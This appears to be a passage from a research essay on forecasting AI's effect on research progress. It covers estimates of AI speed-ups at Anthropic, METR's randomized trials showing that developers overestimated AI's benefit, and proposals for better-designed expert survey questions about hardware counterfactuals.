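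Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's code output rather than opinions about productivity. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that research output rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because some of the extra code may be long-winded or barely useful. He notes that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's best guess is that AI speeds up Anthropic's employees by a factor of about 1.55. The poll result of 4 is the highest of these three estimates for the same company.

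In METR's pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters forecast progress itself. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%.

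Unlike the hardware question, this question has a defined unit. The definition of effective compute allowed a team about three months to adapt older algorithms to more computing power. Some participants still seem to have interpreted the terms differently, as METR learned from their written reasons. The forecasts are also conditional, which is different from estimating an effect, because news that AI had beaten human researchers would change a forecaster's view of many things at once, including how fast AI had already been improving.

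### A trial that checked the answers

METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates of AI's effect on their work with an experiment on the same people, using the same measure. In that study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

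Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Most tasks could be finished in about two hours. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent on each task, including changes after another developer reviewed the work, and usually recorded their screens.

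The study covered 246 tasks. The table compares what people expected with what happened.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After the study, the developers believed that AI had shortened their working time by a fifth, but it had lengthened it by about a fifth. Their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. The outside experts did worse, although the researchers had offered to pay them for accuracy.

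Confusing wording probably does not explain this, because developers gave nearly the same answers to two quite different questions. Before the tasks, they estimated how long each one would take with and without AI, and the researchers calculated the effect from those times. Afterwards, they gave a single number for how much faster AI had made them, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning twice as slow.

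The developers also knew their work well. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they could not judge how much difference AI made. When they were allowed to use it, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some found this less tiring, which may have made the work feel faster.

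The result applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with the AI tools of early 2025. The confidence interval is also wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new group 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

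*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI. Developers' predictions may therefore be some guide to where AI helps, even if the predicted savings are too large.

### From one task to a whole field

The developers had nearly every advantage that people answering the hardware question lack. They were judging their own work, which they had just done both with and without the input. Each task took hours, so they could compare many of them. Someone judging hardware can't compare the decade with one in which hardware progressed differently, and much of the relevant work took place in laboratories they never visited. If people can be wrong by 40 points under the easier conditions, a similar error in the hardware median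 would not be surprising.

A larger sample would not necessarily help, because the developers, economists and machine learning experts all overestimated the benefit of AI.

The trial provides much less evidence about whether the hardware answers are too high or too low. Developers may have overrated AI tools because the tools were new and pleasant to use, and neither reason applies to a decade of cheaper chips. A judgement about a field also includes effects that the trial excluded, such as projects that people would never have started without the input. The trial couldn't capture such projects because the developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

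### A better hardware question

Most of the faults in the hardware question are fixable. One version could read:

> Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar buys grew at an average rate equivalent to about 17-fold in ten years for chips released from 2006 to 2021. Suppose it had instead grown only 4-fold, at a steady rate, from the start of 2011 to the end of 2020. Suppose also that laboratories had employed the same researchers and spent the same amount on computing each year as they really did, but could have looked for different algorithms. How many years behind the real ones would the best AI systems have been at the end of 2020? Give your best estimate, and a range that you think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

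The premise has a source and the period has dates, so respondents can check the figure and nobody has to guess what "n years" means. A 4-fold rise also contains only half as many doublings as the real rise. This wording takes perhaps ten seconds longer to read.

The **fixed conditions** add about 20 seconds and keep one person from imagining the same spending while another imagines an investment slump. To estimate how spending would have responded, a survey team could ask a random half of respondents to assume that laboratories choose their own budgets, then compare the two groups' answers. This takes respondents no longer, but halves the number of answers to each version.

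Asking for a delay in years avoids the argument over units. The answers can also be compared directly with measurements, which imply a delay of about six months for recent language models if spending and algorithms stay the same. If the median answer for a similar period and the same conditions were four years, respondents could not attribute the gap to measuring progress differently. Giving a range takes respondents about half a minute more, but it separates those who are sure of their answer from those who are guessing.

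Asking about **several cut sizes** shows how the delay grows as the cut gets deeper. Besides the 4-fold rise, respondents could consider an 8-fold and a 2-fold rise, which remove about one and three of the four real doublings. Delays of one, two and three years for the 8-fold, 4-fold and 2-fold rises would mean that each missing doubling adds a similar delay. Someone who thinks laboratories had computing to spare might answer zero, zero and three. A respondent whose delays get shorter as the cut gets deeper has probably misread the question. The two extra answers take about a minute.

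A **joint cut** would show whether respondents think hardware and algorithms contribute separately. Respondents would give two more answers, one for slower algorithmic progress alone and one for slower progress in both hardware and algorithms, which might take them a minute and a half.

**Randomised examples** would measure anchoring directly. One group could see an example answer of one year, another six years, and a third no example. This adds almost no time but needs a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, each group needs about 100 people for a good chance of detecting a one-year shift. AI Impacts got only 64 answers to its hardware question in 2016.

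**Written reasons** would show whether respondents had understood the question, as they did in METR's pilot. Writing them might take three minutes, so it would make sense to ask only some respondents for them.

### Questions with known answers

The most demanding addition is a set of *calibration questions*, whose answers the survey team knows and the respondents do not. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four, on near-term events such as the arrival of self-driving cars. Before they knew all the outcomes, they tried treating any forecast of 0% or 100% as a sign of poor judgement. Of the 157 experts, 41 had made at least one such forecast, but taking this into account gave inconclusive results.

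The developers in METR's trial would have scored reasonably well on calibration questions about how long a task takes, but they still misjudged the effect of AI. Calibration questions for experts on hardware should therefore include some about the effect of changing one thing, such as how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer, which experiments have measured.

Calibration questions are central to **Cooke's method**, which engineers and risk analysts use when data are scarce. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for every quantity, including about ten with known answers. If each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, about nine of the ten should do so. An expert for whom only four ranges contain the true value is overconfident and gets little or no weight in the final estimate. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges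 get more weight.

Researchers have tested the method by holding back some of the known answers. Weighting experts by their scores has usually performed better overall than weighting them equally, mainly because it gives narrower ranges. These tests covered quantities that someone could eventually measure, so they support using the method for hardware only if skill on the calibration questions carries over to questions about an imagined decade.

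The **Sheffield framework** relies on discussion instead of scores. A facilitator gives a small group the same summary of the evidence, and each expert first writes down an estimate privately so that a confident speaker cannot set everyone's starting point. The experts then compare their estimates, explain their differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The discussion would be a good way to discover that two experts meant different things by "progress". There is less direct evidence that the framework makes estimates more accurate, and a persuasive expert can still lead the group to a wrong answer.

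The table gives rough guesses at how much time each change would add for a respondent.

| Change to the question | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Sourced premise and dates | 10 seconds |
| Fixed conditions | 20 seconds |
| Delay in years, with a range | 30 seconds |
| Two more cut sizes | 1 minute |
| Slower algorithms, alone and with slower hardware | 1½ minutes |
| Randomised examples | Almost none |
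| Written reasons | 3 minutes |
| Eight calibration questions | 6 minutes |

The whole set would add about twelve and a half minutes, which is too much for one topic in a survey that already takes about 16 minutes. Many people who took METR's 2026 survey complained of fatigue. A large survey could leave out the written reasons and calibration questions, which would cut the added time to about three and a half minutes. A paid panel of ten to twenty people, preferably including some who have managed computing budgets at large laboratories, could answer the full version.
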